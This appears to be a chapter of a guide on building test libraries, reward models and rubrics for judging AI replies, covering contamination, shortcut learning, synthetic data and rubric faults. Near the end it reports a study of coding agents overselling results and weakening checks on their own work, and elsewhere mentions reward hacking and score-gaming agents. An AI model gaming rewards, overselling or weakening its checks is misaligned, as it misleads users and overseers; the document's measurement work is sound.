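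Limiting what the team learns from each test need not slow progress. On eight datasets, Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models and told them only whether each new model beat the best so far. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. When agents could read the test data and were told to maximize their score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded results were more than 10% better on that data than on fresh data. The person holding the sealed entries should therefore report only what the decision requires and never hand over the list of errors. The team can study errors in the working entries instead.

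### Leakage into training data

Test entries can also end up in a model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. Developers may collect the test files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may also train on similar questions, or include the test on purpose to get a better score. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on data that included three copies of six tests scored an average of 10.8 points higher than one trained on a similar amount of clean data.

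*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaked questions in four publicly available models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with its reference answer and neither had been in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a misspelling of "example" in one of them. When the researchers gave leaked questions no credit, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. The rule is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points under the same rule, so heavy leakage can be avoided.

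A test's grading rules can leak, as well as its questions. The same researchers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying the vocal ranges. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it included the four ranges used in the hidden grading test. An automatic judge also found signs of such hidden rules in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A library's labels and reasons therefore need the same protection as its replies.

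Contamination can make a test no longer useful. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a test built from public software projects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact problem details for some tasks. It recommends protecting published tests with passwords and filtering training data for *canary strings*, unique sequences of characters that mark a document as test material.

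A private library can leak too, most easily through the developer's own records. The cover letter entry came from a real conversation in the invented team's product, and that conversation is still in the logs. If the developer trains its next model on those logs, the sealed request will be in the training data even though nobody opened the sealed file. A canary string in the file won't help, because the original conversation doesn't contain it, so the team also has to exclude the source conversations from training. Removing exact copies may not be enough, because *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data can still lead a model to the answer.

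### Renewing the test with fresh entries

The team can renew an overused test set by collecting new cases, having people judge them, and sealing them before anyone tunes a measure on them. The old sealed entries can then join the working part of the library, where people can study the errors. Anthropic likewise keeps adding to its web search tests as new problems come up.

Recent entries can still be contaminated. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which describes a regularly updated test of language models, notes that a recent publication date doesn't prove a test set is uncontaminated. Next month, a user may ask about the seasons in almost the same words as the person preparing the school talk. The team should compare each new entry with the working ones and put close matches in the working part.

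Changing the details of old entries takes less work than finding new ones, and it can reveal whether exposure to the originals has inflated a model's scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared two models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder. Singh found that much of the benefit of exposure survives rewording, so altered entries are a weaker replacement than new ones.

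The same uncertainty affects a comparison between old and new entries. If a judge model agrees with people on 86% of the old sealed entries and 78% of the new ones, the old entries may be overused or the new ones may be harder. Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers lost 3 to 15 points on a newly collected version of a famous test, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, not because researchers had overused the test. The team can check which explanation is right by running a judge model that nobody has tuned on either set. If its agreement also falls by about eight points, the new entries are probably harder. If it does equally well on both, the old score was probably inflated.

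## Training a classifier or reward model on the library

The team has set aside 200 of its 500 entries for testing, leaving 300 for building a measure. It can show a few of those 300 to a judge model, train a classifier on their labels, or train a reward model on pairs of better and worse replies. Prose quality is a good case for comparing these methods because researchers have collected professional writers' corrections of AI text, trained scorers on them, and tested the scorers against general-purpose judge models.

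### Three ways to use judged cases

*Few-shot judging* puts some judged cases into a judge model's prompt. The team might paste in five entries with their labels and reasons, then add a new reply for the model to label. The model doesn't change, so the team can swap examples and see the effect within minutes.

To train a *classifier* on the labels, the developer takes an existing language model and adds a small output layer that produces the probability that a reply is tactful. The developer then trains the model further, which is called *fine-tuning*, until the probabilities are high for successes and low for near-misses and failures. If people gave marks out of ten instead of labels, a similar model can learn to predict the mark.

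A pairwise reward model learns from two replies to the same request, one of which people judged better. Training adjusts its scores to reduce

loss = −ln σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here s₊ is the score of the better reply and s₋ the score of the worse one. The sigmoid function σ converts the difference s₊ − s₋ into the probability that the better reply wins, as in the first section. Suppose a new model gives 0.4 to the good reply about the seasons and 1.2 to the version with "as most children know". The difference is −0.8, σ(−0.8) is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. After some training the scores are 1.5 and 0.2, so the difference is 1.3, σ(1.3) is 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference has size 1 − σ, which fell from 0.69 to 0.21, so the pairs that the model gets wrong have the most effect on training.

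Pairs take more preparation than labels. For example, the library contains the reply "Doubling sales is a great hook!" but no better reply to the same request, so someone would have to write one. But *UniCreative* (2026) argues that comparisons suit creative writing better than scores do, because "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference.

### What professional writers changed

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) built a library of corrected AI prose. They took paragraphs from *New Yorker* fiction and from published travel, food and personal writing, and used GPT-4o to turn each one into a writing instruction. They then had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each answer about a third of the 1,057 instructions, telling the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

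Eight writers first edited 200 of the resulting paragraphs and named each fault in their own words, producing 50 names. The researchers merged names with similar meanings, such as "Show don't tell" and "Unnecessary because implied", and kept the seven categories that at least four of the writers had used. Over two and a half months, 18 writers then edited all 1,057 paragraphs, assigned each edit to a category, and scored each paragraph out of ten before and after editing. They made 8,035 edits and chose "Other" for only ten of them.

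Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18%, and clichés for 17%. The rest dealt with purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense. The three models had these faults in similar proportions. The researchers named the collection LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished".

The writers agreed more about where the faults were than about what to call them. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs. All three objected to "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary explanation. Their agreement on which passages to mark was 0.57, where 1 means that one writer's marked passages fall entirely within another's. It dropped to 0.23 when the categories also had to match. The scores they gave the paragraphs varied even more. One writer's median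 score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers rescaled each writer's scores before using them.

If an edit improves a paragraph, the original and edited versions give a comparison that doesn't depend on how generously a writer scores. To check whether the edits were improvements, twelve of the writers ranked different versions of 200 paragraphs they hadn't edited. They put the professionally edited version first 65% of the time and the original last 60%, with a version edited by a language model usually in between. The edited version is therefore better than the original in most LAMP pairs, but probably not in a fair number of them.

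### A scorer trained on the edits

A later paper, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), trained scorers on 1,000 pairs from LAMP, which had grown to 1,282 pairs. The best scorer is a version of ModernBERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. It learned both to pick the better paragraph of a pair and to predict each paragraph's mark.

They tested it on the Writing Quality Benchmark, which combines 4,729 comparisons from five sources. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; guessing would get 50%. It omits the smallest source, which has 144 comparisons, but the average includes it. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model, o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model, and Pangram is a program that detects AI-written text.

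| Scorer | Human v. AI text | LAMP versions | Human v. human text | Crowd votes on AI text | Average of five sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on LAMP | 99.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Pangram | 100.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork | 90.3 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 39.5 | 40.3 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 7.5 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

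The trained scorer beats o3 by ten points on average, but much of that lead comes from pairs that compare human text with AI text. Pangram gets a perfect score on those pairs just by identifying which text is AI-written. Without them, the trained scorer's average falls to 67.9 and its lead over o3 to about four points. The LAMP column is better evidence that the scorer learned something about prose, because every paragraph there began as an AI draft. The scorer does far better than Pangram on LAMP, though the labels come from the same circle of writers who supplied its training data. On crowd votes, the scorer does no better than chance.

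The researchers then used the scorer to choose text. A model fine-tuned on the writers' edits produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, the highest-scoring edit, and an edit picked at random from those that had scored at least as high as the draft. The average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the highest-scoring one, so most of the improvement came from choosing the highest-scoring edit. The writers' preferences matched the scores 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time, so such a small difference is weak evidence that one text is better.

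### Tests by other researchers

The scorer has done worse on other kinds of text. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,133 sets of four stories, and it picked the preferred story 24.0% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o picked it 66.3% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scorer, because it was trained on single paragraphs and because four language models chose most of the preferred stories by vote before people checked them. Still, the result is a clear reason not to use a paragraph scorer on whole stories.

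*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compares the same scorer's output with human judgments of whether a text is "slop", meaning low-quality AI writing. The correlation was 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for answers to questions. For news, the correlation with the number of passages people had marked as faulty was higher, at 0.48. The scorer seems to track the number of faults better than it tracks people's overall verdicts.

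*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) also raises doubts about any scorer that relies on telling human prose from AI prose. In the experiment, 28 trained writers and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges who didn't know the source preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned models on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. A scorer that always favored human text would have matched most of the experts' judgments only before fine-tuning. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI text in both conditions, so a scorer trained on their choices would have learned different preferences from one trained on the experts'.

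### How many cases each method needs

Few-shot judging needs only a handful of examples in the prompt, and more may not help. Five examples raised GPT-4o's average on the benchmark from 40.9% to 54.3%, but adding more didn't raise it further. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked models to find faulty passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precision was 0.43 with two examples, 0.46 with five and 0.44 with 25. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, five examples made o3-mini's explanations sound more like those of human annotators but hardly changed which passages it marked. Newer models may use examples better. The team also needs judged cases to check the model's judgments. AI Evals FAQ's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025) says a judge model needs more than 100 labelled examples, plus weekly maintenance.

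Fine-tuning on labels or marks has worked with about 2,000 cases. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 1,920 pieces of writing feedback that people had rated. The resulting scores correlated at 0.87 with human ratings of how specific the feedback was, but only 0.54 with ratings of whether it identified the story's biggest problem. So the number of cases needed depends on the quality being measured as well as the method.

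Chakrabarty and colleagues reached 67.7% on the benchmark by training on pairs from just 1,000 edited paragraphs. Training on scores for the same paragraphs, before and after editing, gave 73.4%, and training on both gave 74.3%, so scores were more useful than pairs in this case. Xia and colleagues used about 100,000 pairs for whole stories, but they don't show that fewer would have failed.

The tact team's 300 working entries are enough to write and check a few-shot judge, but they are a small set for fine-tuning. Only 90 are near-misses, so the team has at most 90 closely matched pairs of a near-miss and a success. It would do better to start with the few-shot judge and see where it disagrees with people, which will also show what kinds of case to collect next.

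### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a model learns a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but isn't the quality itself. Suppose 108 of the 120 working successes are longer than 25 words, and 72 of the 90 clear failures are shorter. A classifier trained on these 210 replies could label long replies tactful and short ones not tactful, and classify 180 of them (86%) correctly. If 81 of the 90 near-misses are also long, the same rule would classify only nine of them correctly.

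General-purpose reward models may depend on similar shortcuts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, after removing texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length. Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to chance, although such models can reach 95% on a standard test that includes factual errors and unsafe replies. Two of the four have identical published English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same English average. This may be a copying error, so the 52.7% is somewhat uncertain.

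Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better on average in the same test, and one reached 81.8% in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the 81.8% score. *RMGAP* (2026) finds the opposite pattern on its writing tasks, where a reward model that only outputs a score got 67.7% and one that writes a verdict got 62.4%.

A shortcut can do much more damage once a developer trains on the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties added during training on creative writing, including one for stories padded to well over 2,000 words and one for dialogue that only sounds profound. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that judges with better accuracy on a fixed test can be worse to train on.

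### Training on a reference and its flawed copies

Near-miss pairs help prevent a reward model from learning shortcuts because the features both replies share cancel when their scores are compared. Suppose the model's score is *a* times the length plus *b* times the number of belittling phrases. If both replies in a pair have the same length, the difference between their scores depends on *b* but not *a*. Training can then reduce the loss on that pair only by making belittling phrases lower the score.

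Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, used this idea to train a reward model for reasoning, the steps a model writes down before its answer. They started with 3,000 school mathematics problems and 3,000 programming problems, each with reference reasoning. A language model then made several copies of each reference, adding a specified kind of fault to each copy and changing as little else as possible. Each subject had seven kinds of fault, such as an arithmetic slip or a forgotten special case.

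Two details of the method make it harder for the reward model to rely on shortcuts. The instructions for mathematics require the language model to carry an error through the later calculations, so the reward model can't succeed just by looking for contradictions. Some flawed copies also replace useful steps with wordy filler, which trains the reward model not to reward length for its own sake. Each training step uses a reference and four flawed copies for the same problem. The reward model learns from the pairwise loss given above and from marks that a judge model assigned using a rubric.

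Han and colleagues then used the reward model to train a planner, which writes reasoning that a second model, which is not trained, uses to write the final answer. On programming tasks with one 7-billion-parameter model, 54.9% of the answers were correct, compared with 52.3% when training rewarded only correct answers. The reasoning was also shorter, averaging 136 tokens instead of 166, so the improvement didn't come from padding.

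This is only modest support for near-miss training. The reward for the planner also depended on whether its reasoning helped the second model. When the researchers removed that condition but kept the reward model, the result fell to 51.6%, lower than the result from training on correct answers alone. They also didn't train a comparable reward model on easier failures, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the near-misses from that of the rest of the method.

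Near-misses can introduce shortcuts of their own. If the team creates every near-miss by adding an insult, such as "as most children know", the better reply will always be shorter, and the scorer may learn to prefer brevity. The team should make some near-misses by cutting something useful, such as the new slide, and others by replacing words. LAMP may have a slight bias of this kind, since the writers' deletions outnumbered their insertions by more than two to one.

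A scorer can also learn to recognize who wrote a text instead of judging its quality. When Xia and colleagues trained on human stories paired directly with AI ones, training converged quickly but the scorer performed poorly. They attribute this to the large gap in quality and to surface differences between the stories. They instead had two language models continue the same story, showed only one of them the human author's continuation, and counted that model's version as better. For tact, the team could have the person who writes the near-misses also make harmless changes to some successes, and have judges confirm that these still succeed.

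### Expanding a small library with synthetic cases

A language model can turn a few hundred cases into thousands. The team could ask one for five belittling versions of each of its 120 working successes and have 600 new near-misses by the end of the day. These would cover many ways of being condescending about many subjects, so the scorer would be less likely to memorise one phrase. Xia and colleagues produced most of their 100,000 pairs with language models, for example by having a model worsen only the ending of a human-written story. Training on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on their test from 53.5% to 75.0%, though language models also helped to choose the right answers in that test.

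Models can also write the reasons for judgments. LAMP's writers hadn't explained their preferences, so Chakrabarty and colleagues got five sample explanations from two professional writers and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the rest in the same style. Training a large Llama model with these explanations raised its benchmark score from 57.6% to 70.2%, even though the test included none. The much smaller ModernBERT scorer still did better without explanations.

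Synthetic cases can underrepresent faults that the generator misses. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, o3-mini mostly flagged wordiness and often missed problems with tone and coherence that people had marked. A library expanded by such a model would contain many examples of wordiness and few of a patronising tone. GPT-5 flagged too much when asked about one fault at a time. It found bias in 91% of the texts, while human annotators found it in 14%.

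Using a second model to check the first may not help if both have the same tendencies. In LAMP, "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the AI paragraphs, and all three models overused many of the same phrases. Labels can also be systematically backwards. GPT-4o, given no examples, agreed with the benchmark on only 7.5% of the pairs that set human text against AI text. If it had labelled those pairs for training, more than nine in ten labels would have been wrong, and adding pairs would only have reinforced the same preference in the scorer.

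People therefore need to judge a random sample of the synthetic cases. Xia and colleagues assumed that each of their 30,000 rewritten stories was worse than the human original, and they checked this on 20 examples. Even if the assumption held for all 20, up to about 14% of the pairs (more than 4,000) could still be wrong at 95% confidence. Checking 300 pairs without finding an error would lower that limit to about 1%.

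The team should label synthetic cases as synthetic and make them only from the working entries, because variants of sealed entries would leak test data into training. Variants inherit the library's gaps, so entries that involve only adults will mostly produce more cases about adults.

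## Writing a rubric from the library

A rubric is a written list of criteria. A person or a judge model checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the answers into a score. A classifier trained on the library gives a score without a reason, whereas anyone on the team can read a rubric, object to an item and change it. The near-misses among the working entries are a good source of criteria.

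### From a pair of replies to a question

The invented team splits its 300 working entries in half, keeping related entries in the same half. It reads one half while writing the criteria and tries the criteria out on the other, which contains 60 successes, 45 near-misses and 45 clear failures. The counts below are also invented.

1. Compare a success with its near-miss. The good reply about the seasons and one of its near-misses differ only in the words "as most children know".
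2. Name the difference. The judge's recorded reason is that those words belittle the user.
3. Write a yes-or-no question to which "yes" is the good answer. The first draft is "Does the reply avoid mentioning what other people know?"
4. Try it on the other half. Nine of the 60 successes get a "no", mostly because they reassure the user with something like "Most people learn it the way you did". Of the 20 near-misses that judges had called condescending, 14 get a "yes", including one that opens with "A quick search would have told you".
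5. Repair the question or drop it. The team changes it to "Does the reply avoid suggesting that the user should have known better?" Now only two successes get a "no", and so do 17 of the 20 condescending near-misses.

The first draft of the question copied the wording of one example, while the second is based on the judge's reason and so also covers condescending replies that use other words. Because the team revised the question after seeing where it gave wrong answers, they have to use the sealed entries for the final test.

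Some questions can't be repaired. Suppose the team has tested the three edited versions of the good reply and found that opening with "Wrong" makes a correction curt. It tries the question "Does the reply avoid the word 'wrong'?" but drops it because it fails several replies that were judged successful, such as "The percentage is wrong, but the real one is still impressive".

Other questions need to be split. A grader can answer "yes" to "Does the reply correct the error clearly?" for the earlier reply that buried its correction under praise, because the correction itself is accurate. The team replaces the question with three: whether the reply makes clear which claim is false, whether it gives the correct fact, and whether the correction comes before any praise.

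The rubric also needs a note limiting it to cases where the user is about to present a false statement as true, which is what the judges decided about the short story. Because people's criteria drift as they grade, the team dates the rubric and retests it whenever the labels change.

### Adding up the answers

The usual score is a weighted sum. Let c_j be 1 if the answer to question j is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and let w_j be the question's weight. For k questions,

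score = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores from rubrics of different lengths can be compared. The table shows the team's rubric applied to four replies about the seasons.

| Question | Weight | Good reply | "As most children know" | "Wrong. It's the tilt." | "Here is your slide." |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes clear which claim is false? | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
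| Gives the correct fact? | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corrects before any praise? | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoids suggesting the user should have known better? | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the requested work, using the correct fact? | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Avoids a one-word dismissal? | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score | 12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The team added the last question after noticing that the curt reply scored 9 out of 10 without it. Even with that question, both near-misses score 0.75, although people judged them failures. In a weighted sum, strengths can make up for a fault that should be decisive. The team could instead treat some questions as requirements, so that a "no" on any of them fails the reply whatever its total.

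A reply can also get full marks without being tactful. Suppose the user with the eulogy receives this: "The part about the war is false. It ended in 1918, and she was born in 1921. Corrected eulogy below." Every answer is "yes", but most judges would find the reply too brisk for someone who is grieving. The team can add a question about bereavement, but the same thing may then happen with a user who is frightened or nine years old, because the questions cover only the differences that somebody has noticed and named.

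### Rubrics as rewards

HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics on a much larger scale. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, roughly ten for each, and a judge model checks answers against them. The survey reports that leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

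Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics of this kind into a training signal. They had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. Each rubric has seven or eight items on average, of four types:

- *Essential* items, with a weight of 1.0, cover what an answer must contain. For a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, one such item requires a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.
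- *Important* items, with a weight of 0.7, cover things like explaining why the doctor should correct the acidity only partly at first.
- *Optional* items, with a weight of 0.3, cover helpful extras.
- *Pitfall* items, with a weight of 0.9, describe common mistakes. An answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

The researchers tried two ways of getting a reward from a rubric. In one, a judge model checked each item, and the score was the weighted sum above. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark out of ten. The single mark worked better overall, though the sum makes it easier to see why an answer scored as it did.

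The best method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, and its score on a multiple-choice science test by 7%, compared with training on a judge's mark without a rubric. A smaller experiment compared sources of rubrics, using 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% |
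| Mark out of ten, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

These results favour rubrics, but the HealthBench comparison may overstate their advantage. GPT-4o-mini assigned the training rewards and also graded the finished models' answers in the main comparison, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem, and the gain there was smaller.

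A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues explain that general criteria miss what a particular question requires. The tact team's six questions are also general, but the team could fill in the details for each request, so that "Gives the correct fact?" becomes "Explains that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons?"

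In another test on the same 1,000 conversations, the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged, and removing only the labels that mark importance raised it to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that pitfalls written by a language model may not help because predicting a model's common mistakes often takes human experience. A team that has collected real failures can base its pitfalls on those instead of predicting them.

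### From collected errors to a reward

In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) built rubrics entirely from failures in mathematics and programming, where they could check the results against known answers.

1. They collected 200 solutions by a small model that had reached the wrong answer.
2. They gave another language model each solution, the problem and the correct answer, and asked what had gone wrong. It wrote each error up as an item with a description of under 25 words, a keyword, and signs by which to recognise the error in other solutions.
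3. During training, a judge model tagged each new solution with keywords, then checked it against only the items filed under them. This keeps the job manageable, since a rubric made in this way can have about 250 items.
4. If any item applied, the solution earned a reward of 0. Otherwise it earned 1.

Before this training, the small model solved 5.5% of the mathematics problems in the test. Training with a judge model without a rubric raised this to 10.5%, and training with the rubric raised it to 15.2%. A reward based on known answers gave 16.1%, but it needed an answer for every training problem. The test had 340 problems, so the rubric-trained model solved about three fewer than the model trained on known answers. The figure for each trained model comes from the point in its training run that scored best on the test problems, so all three are probably too high. In programming, the rubric-trained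 model solved only two of 80 problems, and the model trained without a rubric solved none.

The rubric reward worked best when the researchers added a penalty for very short reasoning. A likely explanation is that a solution with few steps has few places where the listed errors could appear. Similarly, if the team wrote a tact rubric only from belittling and dismissive replies, a reply that never mentioned the mistake would get full marks. Adding items drawn from successful replies, such as making clear which claim is false, prevents this.

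Correct answers aren't available for every fault. In August 2026, researchers studied how often coding agents, which write and run software for a user, oversell their results or weaken the checks on their own work. They gave a language model a plain description of each fault, rubrics for unrelated faults, and transcripts that people had annotated. They used it to draft two rubrics, which they rewrote by hand where necessary. They then ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases flagged as severe, revised the wording, and compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. Next, they used a second model to generate arguments that the fault was absent from each severe case, read the disagreements, and revised the rubrics again. They found severe cases of each fault in just under 2% of 8,600 sessions.

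These rubrics contain cases as well as criteria. In one case, an agent listed a navigation link under "Verified working" although it had no way of seeing the page. The rubric counts this as overselling, but marks it as a close call and not severe, because the agent had good reason to expect the link to work and the user could check it at a glance. In another, an agent's claims matched its test results exactly, which the rubric doesn't count as overselling. A judge model can use these cases to interpret words like "misleading" that the criteria leave vague.

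Reading the cases flagged as severe is a good way to remove false alarms, but it reveals little about the cases a rubric misses. A team short of time could also read a few dozen unflagged sessions. The researchers also chose not to measure laziness, because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something it could easily have done.

### How much a bad rubric costs

A poor rubric can make a judge model less accurate than having no rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested this on pairs of answers in which the worse answer was more polished. A language model wrote several rubrics for each pair, GPT-5 rated the rubrics from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 300 pairs with at least one good and one poor rubric. They then asked two small models they had trained as judges to choose the better answer.

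| Rubric given to the judge | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Chosen at random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Poor | 49.3% | 39.6% |
| Good | 74.7% | 58.5% |

For Qwen3-8B, good rubrics raised accuracy by about 13.6 points, while poor ones reduced it to roughly the level of guessing. A team would probably gain less from picking good rubrics than this experiment suggests. GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on whether it distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some rubrics counted as good because they pointed to the right answer. A team writing a rubric for new replies doesn't know which reply is preferred.

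Kawabata and Sugawara then trained a system to cope with poor rubrics. For each pair of answers, a model wrote 16 rubrics, and the researchers measured how each one changed the judge's *margin*:

margin = ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

If a rubric raises the judge's probability for the right answer from 60% to 80%, the margin rises from 0.41 to 1.39. The most helpful rubric and the most misleading one for each pair became training examples. One model learned to write helpful rubrics, and another learned to judge answers while ignoring rubrics that seemed misleading. When nine in ten of the supplied rubrics were poor, the second model, based on Qwen3-8B, was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for a judge that hadn't learned to reject them. Leaving misleading rubrics out of the training hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method that was tested.

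The tact team can use the same measurement without training anything. It already has pairs of replies, one a success and the other a near-miss, and knows which reply people preferred. It can run a judge model on those pairs with and without a proposed rubric question, and reconsider any question that shifts the judge's preference towards the near-miss.

### Nine ways for a rubric to go wrong

Low accuracy shows that something is wrong, but not what to fix. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, therefore sorted the faults into nine types. Experts wrote free-form criticisms of real rubrics and grouped the criticisms by type. They stopped after 85 rubrics, when further ones added no new types. Here is an invented example of each type, using tactful correction as the quality being judged.

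| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective wording | "Is the reply suitably warm?", with no examples of what counts |
| No basis for checking | "Is the new fact true?", with no reference answer |
| Several requirements in one item | "Is it clear, kind and complete?" |
| Missing requirement | No item asks whether the reply corrects the error |
| Too rigid | "Is the correction in the first sentence?" |
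| Redundant items | "Is it polite?" and "Is it courteous?" |
| Easy to game | "Does it contain two reassuring phrases?" |
| Wrong target | "Does it cite an academic source?" |
| Wrong weights | One point for correcting the error, five for the slide's layout |

To test whether software could detect these faults, the researchers damaged copies of 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways. They measured 17 features of each rubric, including the *content validity ratio*, which comes from research on educational and workplace tests. If n of N panel members consider an item essential, its ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2). With five members, an item with four votes scores 0.6, and one with two votes scores −0.2.

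A simple classifier using these features was right 75.0% of the time about which of eight faults the researchers had introduced. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. However, the classifier used the change in each feature from the undamaged original. A team that suspects its only rubric is faulty has no original to compare it with, so it shouldn't expect 75% accuracy.

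Weights need a separate check, because most of the features depend only on the wording. Of the 48 expert rubrics that the researchers could score, ten tended to give more weight to items that the panel considered less essential. The panel was a language model playing five expert roles, so the human experts may have been right in some of these cases. A team can check its own weights by calculating the score of a reply that fails only one crucial item. In the tact rubric, a reply that gives no correct fact but passes every other item scores 10 of 12 points, or 0.83, which is probably too high.

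Even a sound item is useless if the judge model gives credit for things that aren't in the reply. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example in which a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge model gives it the point. To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 replies that had earned credit and had a language model delete whatever had satisfied the item. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but that probably doesn't fully explain rates this high.

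More exact wording can help. A judge may count a passing remark about regions as "considers the patient's location", while "asks for the patient's location" describes something the reply either does or doesn't do. Fan and Yoon accept a new wording only if it keeps the original meaning and improves agreement with judgments set aside for testing. The tact team could run its own deletion test by removing the correct fact from 50 successes and counting how often the judge model still answers "yes" to "Gives the correct fact?"

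### Choosing between a rubric and a trained scorer

A rubric is easier to correct than a trained scorer. When the curt reply scored 9 out of 10, the team could see which questions it had earned points on and add the missing question the same day. Finding out why a classifier gave that reply a high score would take experiments, and correcting the classifier would take new examples and more training. A rubric also needs fewer judged cases to start.

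A trained scorer has the advantage when people can recognise a difference but can't describe it. Given enough examples, it may learn something about how to word a correction for a grieving user without anybody writing a rule. It may also learn to treat long replies as tactful, as classifiers trained on small libraries easily do, with no written rule for anyone to check.

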